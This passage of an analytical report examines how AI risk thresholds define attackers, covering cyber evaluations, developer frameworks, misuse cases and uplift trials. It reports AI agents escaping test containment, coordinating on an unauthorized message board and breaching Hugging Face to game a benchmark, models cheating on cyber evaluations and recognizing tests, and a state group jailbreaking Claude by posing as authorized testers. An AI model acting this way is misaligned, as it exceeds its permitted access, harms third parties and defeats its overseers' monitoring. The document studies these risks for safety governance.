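| Practitioner | Between apprentice and expert | 99% (GPT-5.5) |
| Expert | Typically more than ten years | 71.4% (GPT-5.5) |

Models have improved quickly in every tier. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice tasks in late 2023 and about half two years later. No model completed an expert task before April 2025. A year later, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of expert tasks.

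In May, The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* put Mythos Preview at 68.6%, about three points behind GPT-5.5, a difference that means little. The next models were much further behind. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7.

Models appear to do better on practitioner tasks than on apprentice ones in the table, probably because they were allowed more tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes). AISI allowed Mythos Preview up to 2.5 million tokens per task in the lower two tiers and up to 50 million in the upper two.

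By summer 2026, the tests were becoming too easy to measure the strongest models. In February, AISI had estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, down from an estimate of eight months the previous November. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Both models succeeded nearly every time on the longest tasks in the suite behind these estimates, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. In July, AISI also reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and a model that gets the flag through a shortcut hasn't shown the skill the tier is supposed to represent.

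### From a task's tier to a person's uplift

AISI's tiers describe tasks, which the model attempts without a human partner. To judge uplift, an assessor has to compare the task's tier with the user's skill tier. A model that reliably completes practitioner tasks gives beginners and apprentices a new ability, and saves time for practitioners and experts, who could have done the work themselves.

But a full attack is harder than a single task. AISI built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones", which takes 32 steps to fully take over and would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI concluded only that the model could attack small,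 weakly defended systems once it had access to the network. Against a well-defended company, a beginner using the model might still need the judgment of someone who knows how to avoid detection.

A model's tier also depends on who is using it. Mythos Preview kept improving up to the limit of 100 million tokens, so an attacker who can pay for more tokens gets more capability from the same model. Technical skill has a similar effect, because an attacker who can improve the tools and instructions around a model gets more from it than one who types requests into a chat window. In its Trends Report, AISI said that two weeks of such improvements raised a leading model's score by nearly ten percentage points. The improved setup needed only about 13% as many tokens as the original to reach a 25% success rate.

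### The cyber thresholds in use

Developers disagree more about the actor in cyber than they do in biology.

| Threshold | Actor | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, 2024, enablement level | An amateur | Carrying out sophisticated and severe attacks, such as disrupting critical infrastructure |
| Google DeepMind, 2024, autonomy level | None | Fully automating opportunistic attacks on poorly protected organizations |
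| Google, 2026 | None | Uplift with high-impact attacks that adds expected harm at severe scale |
| Amazon, 2025 | A moderately skilled person | Material help with offensive operations |
| Meta, 2025 | None | Automatically breaking into a well-protected corporate network, among other outcomes |
| OpenAI, High | None | Removing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations |
| OpenAI, Critical | None | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened systems, or carrying out new kinds of attack from a high-level goal |
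| Anthropic | No cyber threshold | None |

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) separated two ways in which a model can add harm. The enablement level covered models that might help an amateur through the difficult steps of severe attacks on important targets, which required expertise. The autonomy level covered models that could automate attacks on poorly protected organizations. Google DeepMind pointed out that people with limited expertise could already carry out such attacks, but automation would make them cheaper and allow many more of them.

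The current version has a single level, which refers only to uplift and expected harm. An assessor can count both effects under it but doesn't have to report which kind of attacker benefits. For weapons, the same framework names low- to medium-resourced actors, so Google evidently sees some value in naming an actor.

Google recommends the same level of security for cyber as for weapons, but for a different reason. For weapons, it argues that the people who gain most probably couldn't steal the model. That argument fails in cyber, where breaking into computers is the skill in question, and Google acknowledges that well-resourced states might want such a model. For cyber, it instead expects automated defenses and social adaptation to limit the damage after a theft.

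Amazon's threshold is the easiest to test with people. Its example of a moderately skilled actor is someone with an undergraduate-level understanding of offensive cyber operations, so an assessor could recruit computer science students and compare their results with and without the model. But this trial would not show whether the model helps experts attack more targets. If a model let an expert attack ten times as many targets with the same chance of success against each, she would do ten times as much damage. Her uplift would still be zero, because uplift is defined as the difference in her chance of success with and without the model.

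OpenAI's High level covers this expert, but a model has to remove different bottlenecks for different attackers. A beginner mostly lacks skill, while a criminal gang is limited mostly by the number of hours its few skilled members can work. A state agency may have plenty of skill and working hours but need new methods that its targets can't recognize.

OpenAI's 2023 draft did refer to people at its Medium level for cyber, which a model reached by making human operators much more productive, for example by doubling their speed on key tasks. In December 2025, after dropping that level, OpenAI explained that High meant models that can develop working exploits for unknown flaws in well-defended systems, or "meaningfully assist with complex, stealthy enterprise or industrial intrusion operations", according to ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use*. Skilled teams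 carry out most complex, stealthy intrusions, so this explanation comes closer to naming experts than the threshold itself does.

Leaving out the actor makes more sense at the Critical level. If a model can plan and carry out an attack from only a high-level goal, a teenager and an intelligence officer who type in the same goal get roughly the same attack. OpenAI describes the danger as catastrophe caused by "unilateral actors", whatever their skill. Attackers would still differ in which goals they choose and how much computing they can pay for.

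Anthropic's policy has no capability threshold for cyberattacks. The May 2025 version listed cyber operations among the capabilities it intended to investigate, without saying what level would trigger stronger safeguards. Anthropic does test its models' hacking skills and ban accounts that misuse them, and it can restrict a model based on the test results. But outsiders can't check such a decision against a threshold set in advance, as they can, at least roughly, with OpenAI's decisions.

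### OpenAI's three Critical models

OpenAI first treated a model as High for cyber in February 2026. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, described several days of test results behind the company's warning about Astra, which later became the first model it rated Critical. Two more models have since received the same rating.

| Model | Main evidence OpenAI gave | Who received it |
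|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | Perfect score on a test of exploit writing; working attacks on a hardened browser and operating system | The public, with advanced cyber features blocked; vetted testers and defenders get more |
| GPT-6.1 Terra (October) | A statement that it meets the threshold | Subscribers, universities, companies and developers, with Astra's protections |
| GPT-6 Cyber (November) | 81 new high-severity Firefox flaws; working exploits for 948 Linux flaws | Selected security customers |

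The evidence for Astra began with ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can turn known flaws into working exploits. Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the material in training, so it built a new version of the benchmark from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google Chrome. Astra succeeded far more often than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unreported flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a hardened browser's protections to run commands on the computer, and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

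This is strong evidence that Astra can do an expert's work. It is less certain that Astra fully meets the first clause of the Critical threshold, under which a model must work without a person's help and exploit flaws of every severity across many well-protected critical systems. The published examples involve a few products, and "expert-led" does not specify how much the experts guided the model. OpenAI may have had more evidence than it published, and treating the model as Critical was the cautious choice because the capability was so close to the threshold.

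OpenAI released Astra to the public two days later. Its *Safety overview* (2026) called Astra the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that the public version was limited to defensive tasks, such as checking code for security problems, and blocked the creation of exploits.

More capable access goes through Daybreak, a program with two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for defenders who look for flaws, analyze malicious software and respond to attacks. Daybreak Red offers models trained specially for authorized offensive testing, according to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*.

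GPT-6.1 Terra shows how little a Critical rating reveals about a model's users. OpenAI's example task for Terra is entering invoices into accounting software, and the model costs half as much as its predecessor. The launch results Help Net Security reported cover professional tasks, coding and error rates, but no cyber tests. Outsiders therefore have to take OpenAI's word for the rating. OpenAI had little reason to exaggerate it, since a Critical rating brings stricter duties, but outsiders also can't tell whether Terra is barely above the Critical threshold or as capable as Astra.

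GPT-6 Cyber came with the most evidence. According to CNA, it helped develop working exploits for 948 Linux flaws, 588 of them previously unknown, and OpenAI reported 304 critical findings to the software's maintainers. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) adds that the model reproduced 1,724 Linux flaws, so it produced a working exploit for 55% of them. GPT-5.6 Sol had managed 166 with the same testing system. On a separate test of attacking computers remotely, GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks. Astra refused them all, even with the access given to vetted defenders, so its score doesn't measure its ability.

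The cost of this work affects which attackers could repeat it. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* cites a TechCrunch report that the Linux bug hunt cost $1.2 million, or about $1,300 per working exploit. That total is slightly above the budget RAND assigns to a criminal syndicate's operation and trivial for a state. A criminal who wanted a single exploit might need far less money, but would first have to obtain a model this capable that didn't refuse.

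All three models have the same rating, but OpenAI gave them to very different people. Although its threshold doesn't specify an actor, OpenAI vets users under its access rules to separate subscribers from professional testers. The Critical level also covers harm the model might cause without a malicious user, which requires other safeguards.

### Two cases at opposite ends of the scale

Anthropic has published reports on people who misused its Claude models for cyberattacks, and two cases from 2025 involve very different attackers.

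In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal who had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organizations, including hospitals, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal then threatened to publish the data, sometimes demanding more than $500,000. The model did much of the technical work of breaking into the networks, helped choose which data to steal, and drafted the ransom notes. Anthropic took the case as a sign that AI had lowered the barriers to sophisticated crime, because one person had done work that would previously have required a team.

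The case is better evidence about staffing than about skill, because a person still directed the 17 intrusions and may have known a fair amount about them. The same report contains a clearer example of a low-skilled attacker, a seller of ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until they pay). Anthropic concluded that he could not have built or repaired the core parts of his product without Claude. He sold it to other criminals for $400 to $1,200, so one person's uplift also spread to others through copies of the software.

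In November 2025 Anthropic reported on a group it called GTG-1002, which it believed with high confidence was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a few of them. It got Claude to help by pretending to do authorized security testing for a legitimate company. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the work, with people making perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. Claude also made mistakes, such as reporting passwords that didn't work, so the group had to check its results.

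Some security researchers doubted how much of this was new. They pointed out that Anthropic hadn't published the technical traces others would need to confirm its account, that the group had relied mainly on ordinary, publicly available tools, and that few of the attacks succeeded. These are reasonable grounds for not treating the 80% to 90% figure as precise. They are weaker grounds for doubting that a capable group found the model useful, since the group presumably wouldn't have kept using a tool that slowed it down.

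### Which attackers gained more

Neither report compares attackers with and without Claude, so neither measures uplift. They do suggest that the ransomware seller gained an ability he lacked. GTG-1002 probably could have attacked any one of its targets without a model, but with one it could work on about 30 using little human labor. Beginners therefore seem to have gained more in new abilities, but the state group may have gained as much or more in the amount of extra work done.

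Experts are divided along similar lines. Jon Abbott, head of the security company ThreatAware, told ITPro that models with the abilities OpenAI described had "dramatically lowered" the barrier to entry for criminals. He sells protection against such criminals, and he was describing the models' abilities, not a measured rise in attacks. In January 2024, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expected AI to help attackers at every level, with less skilled ones gaining most in areas such as writing convincing fraudulent messages. But it thought the more advanced uses would for a time be limited to attackers with good data, expertise and money, mainly states.

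The risk model in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* showed no consistent advantage for either low-level or high-level attackers, which is compatible with both views. Which group gains more seems to depend on the target. Against a small company with poor security, AISI's results suggest that a model can already carry out most of an attack, so a beginner may be nearly as dangerous as an expert. Against a bank with its own security team, the attacker still has to avoid detection and notice when the model is wrong, which favors people who already have those skills.

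The balance may also shift as each generation of models ages. In July 2026 AISI found that recent open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards, performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. A state can spend those months bypassing a closed model's safeguards or trying to steal its weights, while most low-skilled criminals have to wait for a comparable open-weight model. The Vanguard USA reports a related complaint from some security researchers, who argue that Daybreak's limits leave defenders worse off than attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. If the gap stays at four to seven months, a criminal with no special skill could have an open-weight model as capable as Astra by the spring of 2027.

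## When the AI system itself is the actor

The people behind GTG-1002 made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. If that number fell to zero, there would be no human attacker on whom to base a threshold. Someone might still have started the system, perhaps for a harmless reason, but nobody would have asked for the attack or helped carry it out.

Uplift compares a person's chances with and without a model, so it has no meaning when the AI system itself is the actor, and developers have to compare the system with something else. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has three tiers for loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. On complex work, a model in the lowest tier falls short of human experts, one in the middle tier roughly matches them, and one in the highest tier outperforms the best of them. Each tier also describes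 how well the model can deceive people or avoid detection.

The other parts of a threat model change too.

| A human attacker | An AI system acting alone |
|---|---|
| Skill, compared with what the person could do without the model | Ability, compared with human experts or with the controls around the system |
| Intent | Propensity, meaning how often the system behaves harmfully when it has the chance |
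| Number of people | Number of copies running |
| Money and equipment | The accounts, tools and networks the system can reach |

A model's propensity is easier to measure than a person's intent, because a developer can put a model in the same situation ten thousand times, which nobody can do with a terrorist. Trusting the results is harder, because models such as Gemini 4 Argon often recognize tests and may behave differently in them. Tests can also miss rare behavior. If a model misbehaved in one task in a million, most tests would not catch it, but a model running 100 million tasks a day would misbehave 100 times a day.

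Copies of an AI system differ from a population of people because they tend to make the same choices. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of 1,000 copies has a 0.1% chance of attempting an attack. If they choose independently, the chance that at least one tries is about 63%, and when any do, it is usually only one or two. If they all choose alike, the chance of any attack is only 0.1%, but all 1,000 copies take part. The expected number of attackers is one in both cases, so the average doesn't show this difference.

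### "Without human intervention"

The Critical levels in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework use this phrase for both weapons and cyberattacks. It limits human involvement during the work but doesn't specify who starts the work or why. The clauses therefore cover both a terrorist who types one short instruction and a misaligned model, one whose behavior departs from what its developers or users intended.

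OpenAI distinguishes malicious users from misaligned models only in its safeguards. Against a malicious user, it can argue that the model refuses, that monitors would catch the user in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. Vetting users doesn't protect against a misaligned model, whose users may all be honest. OpenAI lists other arguments for that case, for example that the model can't complete harmful tasks alone, consistently follows instructions, or has no way to reach anything it could damage.

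It is unclear what counts as intervention. A person who restarts a crashed program or approves a purchase has literally intervened but has contributed no skill. An assessor who read the phrase strictly could keep a very dangerous model below Critical because of a few trivial human steps. A better test would be whether an untrained person could have done everything the humans did.

OpenAI describes independent action more directly in its "research categories", which have no thresholds. One, long-range autonomy, is the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions, such as a cyberattack, "without being directed by a human". Another covers models that can survive, copy themselves, resist shutdown and acquire resources, whether on instruction or on their own initiative. OpenAI used to track both abilities, along with self-improvement, as Model Autonomy. In April 2025 it kept only self-improvement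 as a tracked category because it considered the threat models for the others too immature.

### Anthropic's replication checkpoint

Anthropic had made a similar change six months earlier. Under its 2023 policy, autonomous replication and adaptation (roughly, the ability to spread to new computers and keep running there without help) triggered stronger safeguards. In October 2024, the company turned this threshold into a checkpoint. A model that reached it would get more testing, and Anthropic would prepare safeguards faster, but the stronger safeguards would no longer apply automatically.

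Anthropic said it had adopted the original threshold partly as a placeholder while it worked out what the threats were. By 2024 it believed that these abilities, at the levels it had first considered, did not require the ASL-3 standard.

A program that can copy itself to a rented server does little damage unless it can also do something harmful there. But a model that can escape its developer's control also weakens every safeguard that depends on that control. In describing its High level for cyber, OpenAI warns that a model able to bypass isolation and monitoring "could compromise OpenAI's ability to track and mitigate all other risks". On that view, the ability to escape matters even in a model with no other dangerous skill yet, because the company may not be able to tell when it acquires one.

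### Sabotage and stealth

Anthropic's current policy has a threshold for "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings". To meet it, a system must be heavily relied on, have extensive access to sensitive assets, and have a moderate ability to pursue goals and deceive. Together these must make it plausible that the system could carry out sabotage that substantially and irreversibly raises the odds of a later global catastrophe.

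If a threshold takes reliance and access into account, whether a model crosses it depends partly on how people use the model. The same model could cross the threshold inside an AI company, where it might influence how its successors are trained or distort the evidence about their safety, and stay below it at a firm that uses the model to write advertisements. A developer can therefore move a model back below the threshold by taking away its access, which wouldn't work if the threshold were based only on ability.

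Anthropic asks what the system could do "if directed toward this goal, either deliberately or inadvertently", so an assessor doesn't have to show that the model intends harm or tends to cause it. Propensity matters later, when the developer argues that sabotage won't happen. At first, that argument can rest mostly on what the model can't do. As models improve, Anthropic expects developers to add access limits, monitoring, and evidence that the model doesn't tend to deceive or sabotage its users. It makes sense to assess capability first, because good behavior in tests can't keep a capable model below the threshold.

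Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* of April 2026 includes a level called Stealth and Situational Awareness, which is a tracked level, the lower of the framework's two kinds of level. It defines situational awareness as the ability to discover and use relevant details of the setting in which a model runs, and stealth as the ability to get around basic oversight. A model reaches the level when it has enough of both that, without further safeguards, Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Google can therefore place a model at this level without finding that it would undermine control, whereas its weapons threshold requires a finding of uplift and added harm.

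Google gives propensity more weight than Anthropic does. It can accept a model at this level if it judges the model very unlikely to have the tendencies that would create a material risk of significant harm. Google requires that judgment before external release and high-risk internal use, but not for further development. It uses RAND's security framework for its research thresholds, but acknowledges that the framework wasn't designed for them. The framework considers attackers who are outsiders or employees, while a model that tried to steal its own weights would already be running on the company's computers.

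### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was running internal cybersecurity tests on several models when AI agents, models that act through software tools, got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the main participant was a highly capable, internal-only research model, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol and running with reduced safeguards. The incident did not involve Astra, for which OpenAI said in August that it could not rule out the Critical cyber level.

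OpenAI asked two independent research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyze what the agents did. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. This looks much more like the invented case in which copies make the same choice than the one in which a single copy misbehaves.

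Nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they had been searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers to ExploitGym, the benchmark they were working on. METR later concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test was scored. On either account, they broke in to do better on the test. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own analysis, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

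This weakens one of the main reassurances about human attackers, which is that few people want to cause mass death. An agent can do serious damage without that aim if the damage helps it finish its task or is a side effect. But agents trying to do well on a test have no reason to cause as much harm as possible, and the July break-in was far smaller than the catastrophes the thresholds describe.

OpenAI concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security. According to CyberScoop, it found that the behavior had emerged in its research environment in May, more than two months before the breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. The evidence for these earlier signs comes mostly from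 OpenAI itself. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the company had asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of July 7 to 13.

### Would a threshold have flagged it?

Thresholds that name a human recipient don't fit the incident, because no one received any help. Amazon's cyber threshold refers to a moderately skilled person, and OpenAI's governance framework to "small organizations". A developer might still have learned from such thresholds that a model was a capable hacker, because a model that could do a criminal's work for him could also do it unprompted. But the warning would have been about what customers might do with the model. Thresholds that don't name a recipient fit the incident better, though some fit better than others.

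| Threshold or category | Would it have covered the July agents? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, High for cyber | Probably, on ability alone |
| OpenAI, Critical for cyber | Probably not; it requires attacks on many hardened critical systems, or new strategies against hardened targets |
| OpenAI, long-range autonomy | Largely, but the category has no threshold |
| OpenAI, second loss-of-control tier | Doubtful; the model must reliably evade many kinds of detection |
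| Anthropic, misaligned AI systems | Unclear; it depends on how far staff relied on the model and what sabotage it could commit |
| Google, stealth and situational awareness | Probably; the agents got around basic controls and used details of their surroundings |

OpenAI's High level would have been the most useful in practice, because the company had been treating models as High for cyber since February. It requires protection against misuse before external release, and protection against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment". The July agents were taking a test, which is not clearly either one. High also requires security controls during development, and whatever controls OpenAI had were not enough.

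The way developers test for human attackers also added to the danger. OpenAI's framework calls for testing a version of the model that almost never refuses, to find out what a determined attacker could get out of it. This is sensible when the only worry is a future user, but it means the model has the fewest safeguards while assessors are asking it to attack things.

Better monitoring would probably have caught the agents. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when OpenAI replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring system, the system raised an alert at a point about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This was an easy test, because OpenAI already knew what had happened when it expanded the system. September brought a fairer test,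 when a model in training reached the internet. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Because the alert came after the model had got out, this kind of monitoring limits an escape but doesn't prevent it.

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI acknowledged that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". Its earlier monitoring had not covered every training and test run in which models used tools. The monitoring now covers all reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, and all evaluations that involve tools, for models "of Sol capability or higher". This is still a capability threshold, but it compares models with one of OpenAI's own, so applying it doesn't require imagining a human attacker. A cutoff of some kind is useful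 because OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the activity it covers.

OpenAI has also begun to report misbehavior separately from its capability ratings. In September, it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* along with six reports of unexpected or concerning behavior over the previous six months. In November, *Managing frontier AI risk* arranged the company's safeguards by stage, with containment during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against both misuse and misalignment after release. This makes a model's own conduct a concern from the start, before the model has any outside users.

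### Does autonomy merge the actor classes?

Capable agents also affect thresholds for human attackers. A novice who can direct an agent that does expert work has an expert working for him, at least in the fields the agent has mastered. If he can run hundreds of copies, he has a team as well. His education and the number of his accomplices would then be poor predictors of what he could do, and a model might cross a novice threshold and an expert one at almost the same time.

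The July incident gives an idea of the scale. If 700 agents worked without a break for three days, they would put in about 50,000 hours, or roughly 25 years of full-time work for one person. The ten professionals in RAND's OC3 operations would need two and a half years to match that. This comparison overstates the agents' advantage, because copies of one model share the same blind spots and may repeat one another's work. Even so, a tenth of those hours would be far beyond a lone attacker.

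Anthropic already stops distinguishing between classes at its threshold for AI that automates research. There it recommends that developers guard against every kind of user, their own employees (including the chief executive), and the AI models themselves.

The opposing argument is that knowledge is only part of what separates these actors. Nuclear weapons are the clearest example. OpenAI moved them to its research categories in 2025, noting that anyone building one would face "significant physical barriers", such as access to fissile material and specialized equipment. An agent with perfect knowledge would not remove those barriers. Money is another part. Anthropic's upper weapons threshold assumes a team with millions of dollars, even though the model takes the place of the missing specialist, and Google's weapons threshold describes actors by their resources alone. Agents also cost money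 to run, and OpenAI's search for Linux flaws cost $1.2 million.

Physical work is a weaker barrier in biology than in nuclear weapons, because a person with money can pay others to do some of it. OpenAI's Critical clause for weapons describes a model "connected to tools and equipment", and OpenAI already considers in its evaluations whether a model can order materials online. As laboratories become more automated, agents may be able to direct more of the work. But someone still has to pay for it, and suppliers can refuse orders.

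A novice may also have trouble controlling an agent. When OpenAI's researchers gave their agents a test, the agents carried out a break-in, and the researchers were far better placed than a beginner to notice the problem. GTG-1002's skilled operators had to check Claude's results. An untrained attacker might accept false results, or find that the agent had pursued a different version of his goal. These problems make him less likely to succeed at what he planned, but the agent could still do harm.

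Autonomy therefore seems likely to merge the classes of actor first in cyber, where agents can do the work and check the results on a computer. In biology, it would narrow the gap between beginners and trained scientists, but at first both would still need a laboratory. As differences in skill shrink, attackers will differ mainly in money, materials and access. Thresholds that describe actors by education, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's novice thresholds do, will then become outdated sooner than thresholds that describe resources with actual figures. Google's threshold describes resources but gives no figures.

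## Testing a model against a line drawn for a particular actor

A threshold that names a human actor depends on what people can do, so the most direct test is to watch people try. In an uplift trial, researchers recruit people who stand in for the actor class and split them at random into two groups. Both groups get the baseline tools, usually the internet, but only one gets the model. Random assignment spreads skill and motivation roughly evenly, so a large difference in results probably comes from the model.

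Researchers cannot ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they give them a stand-in task. The volunteers might write a plan for experts to grade, answer difficult questions or do harmless laboratory work that needs similar skills. Before the trial, the researchers should decide what result would count as crossing the threshold. Afterwards, they have to judge how closely the volunteers resemble people who would attempt an attack.

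### Early trials of planning

The largest early trial appears in OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Everyone had internet access, and half of each group also had GPT-4. Participants wrote answers to five research tasks covering different stages of making and using a biological threat. Graders marked the answers out of 10 without knowing who had used the model.

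GPT-4 raised the average accuracy score by 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 for the students. None of the differences was statistically significant, meaning chance could plausibly have produced them. But OpenAI had applied a strict standard because it was comparing many tasks and measures at once. Fifty comparisons at the usual 5% level would produce two or three false positives on average even if there were no real differences, so researchers demand stronger evidence from each one. According to a footnote, the gain would have been significant if OpenAI had tested only total accuracy.

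OpenAI doubted that this standard suited the problem. Significance tests mainly guard against false alarms, but a developer that wrongly concludes its model is harmless may release it without protection. OpenAI also counted how many people scored at least 8 out of 10, the score it treated as a sign of increased concern. On almost every task, more people reached that score with GPT-4 than without it, but OpenAI didn't know how large an increase would be dangerous.

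The experts' gain was about three and a half times the students', but the groups used different models. The experts had a research version that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the ordinary version and spent some time trying to get around its refusals. The students were also more educated and experienced than OpenAI had expected, with a median age of 25. The study is therefore poor evidence about which class of actor gained more.

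RAND's 2024 study tested teams instead of individuals. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, report that RAND assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model from summer 2023. RAND found no significant difference in how viable the plans were (p = 0.64). If the models had made no difference, chance would have produced a gap at least that large 64% of the time. RAND's teams, which had more time, are closer to a moderately resourced group than OpenAI's individuals, who typically finished in about three hours. But with 15 teams, RAND could have detected only a very large effect.

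Anthropic's 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 found a bigger difference. According to Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of eight to ten contractors had up to two days to write a full plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Gupta and colleagues report uplift of 2.53 times for Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Sonnet 4. Partly because of this trial, Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached its novice threshold.

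With eight to ten people in a group, one unusually able participant can noticeably change the average. A ratio also doesn't show whether any plan would have worked. Scores that rise from 10% to 25% and from 36% to 90% both increase by a factor of 2.5, but only the second ends with a nearly complete plan.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports the trial by Active Site that skeptics cite as evidence that novices would fail anyway. In the summer of 2025, 153 people worked in a laboratory near Boston for 39 four-hour sessions. None had more than two weeks of experience with the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates. Half came from biological sciences and about a third from other technical fields.

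The researchers gave 76 people internet access with AI tools blocked, and 77 people internet access plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Everyone had received safety training and four hours of practice with language models, but no one taught them the laboratory work. They had to choose the materials they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones. Together, the tasks modeled the work of making a virus, using a harmless one. Staff assessed the results without knowing which group each sample came from.

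The researchers judged the models mainly by how many people completed the three core tasks.

| | With models (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) |
| Rate the researchers assumed when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Rate that experts and superforecasters predicted | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Completed the cell culture task alone | 68.8% | 55.3% |

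The researchers lowered the success mark for one core task after the trial ended but before they knew who had used models. Making the change blind was a reasonable precaution against bias, but the need for a change shows how hard it is to choose a good mark in advance.

### What nine successes can show

Only nine people finished, four with models and five without. The ratio of the two success rates is:

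(4 ÷ 77) ÷ (5 ÷ 76) ≈ 0.79

The result is weak evidence of whether the models helped or hindered. People in the model group were about a fifth less likely to succeed, but if two more of them had finished, the ratio would have been 1.18, and the models would have seemed to help.

The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models that cut the success rate by roughly three quarters and with models that multiplied it by more than two and a half. The interval for the difference in success rates runs from about 10 percentage points worse to about 7 points better.

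The trial therefore does not prove that the models gave no uplift. For that, the whole interval would have to lie close to a ratio of 1. The researchers calculate that a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds of success, from 6.6% to about 12%, only 36% of the time. It would miss a tripling of the odds about a quarter of the time. By the standard formula, a trial would need roughly 350 people in each group to detect a doubled success rate 90% of the time.

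The trial also does not support a claim of large uplift. The model group did slightly worse, and the interval excludes a fivefold or tenfold improvement, as well as the rise of ten percentage points in Righetti's scenario. This is some evidence that mid-2025 models did not give beginners large uplift, at least within eight weeks.

The researchers also combined all five tasks in a single statistical model. They estimated that language models make success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the true effect is positive. This analysis uses much more information than the nine successes alone, but the researchers chose it after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than one planned in advance.

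The model group also made more partial progress. It was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked and succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. Some of its members might have finished with more time, or the models might have helped with the easier early steps and then stopped being useful. A longer trial could distinguish between these explanations.

In some ways, the trial made the work easier than a real attacker would find it, because it supplied a working laboratory, simplified some tasks and didn't ask anyone to combine them into one project. In other ways, it made the work harder. Participants couldn't study outside the sessions, had no colleagues to help and used models that are now more than a year old, and 40% of the model group never uploaded an image to a model. The success rates therefore don't translate directly into a real beginner's chances.

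### The Virology Capabilities Test

A trial like this takes months, so developers often use a proxy, a quicker test that stands in for the trial. The best-known proxy for biological risk is SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test. It contains difficult questions about laboratory problems, many with images. For each question, the test-taker has to identify every correct statement in a list and gets no credit for a partly correct answer. Someone guessing at random on a list of five statements would be right about 3% of the time.

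| Who answered | Score |
|---|---|
| Novices with the internet | 5.1% |
| Expert virologists with the internet | 22.2% |
| Novices with models from 2025 | 27.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 alone | 48.3% |
| Claude Mythos Preview alone | 57.4% |

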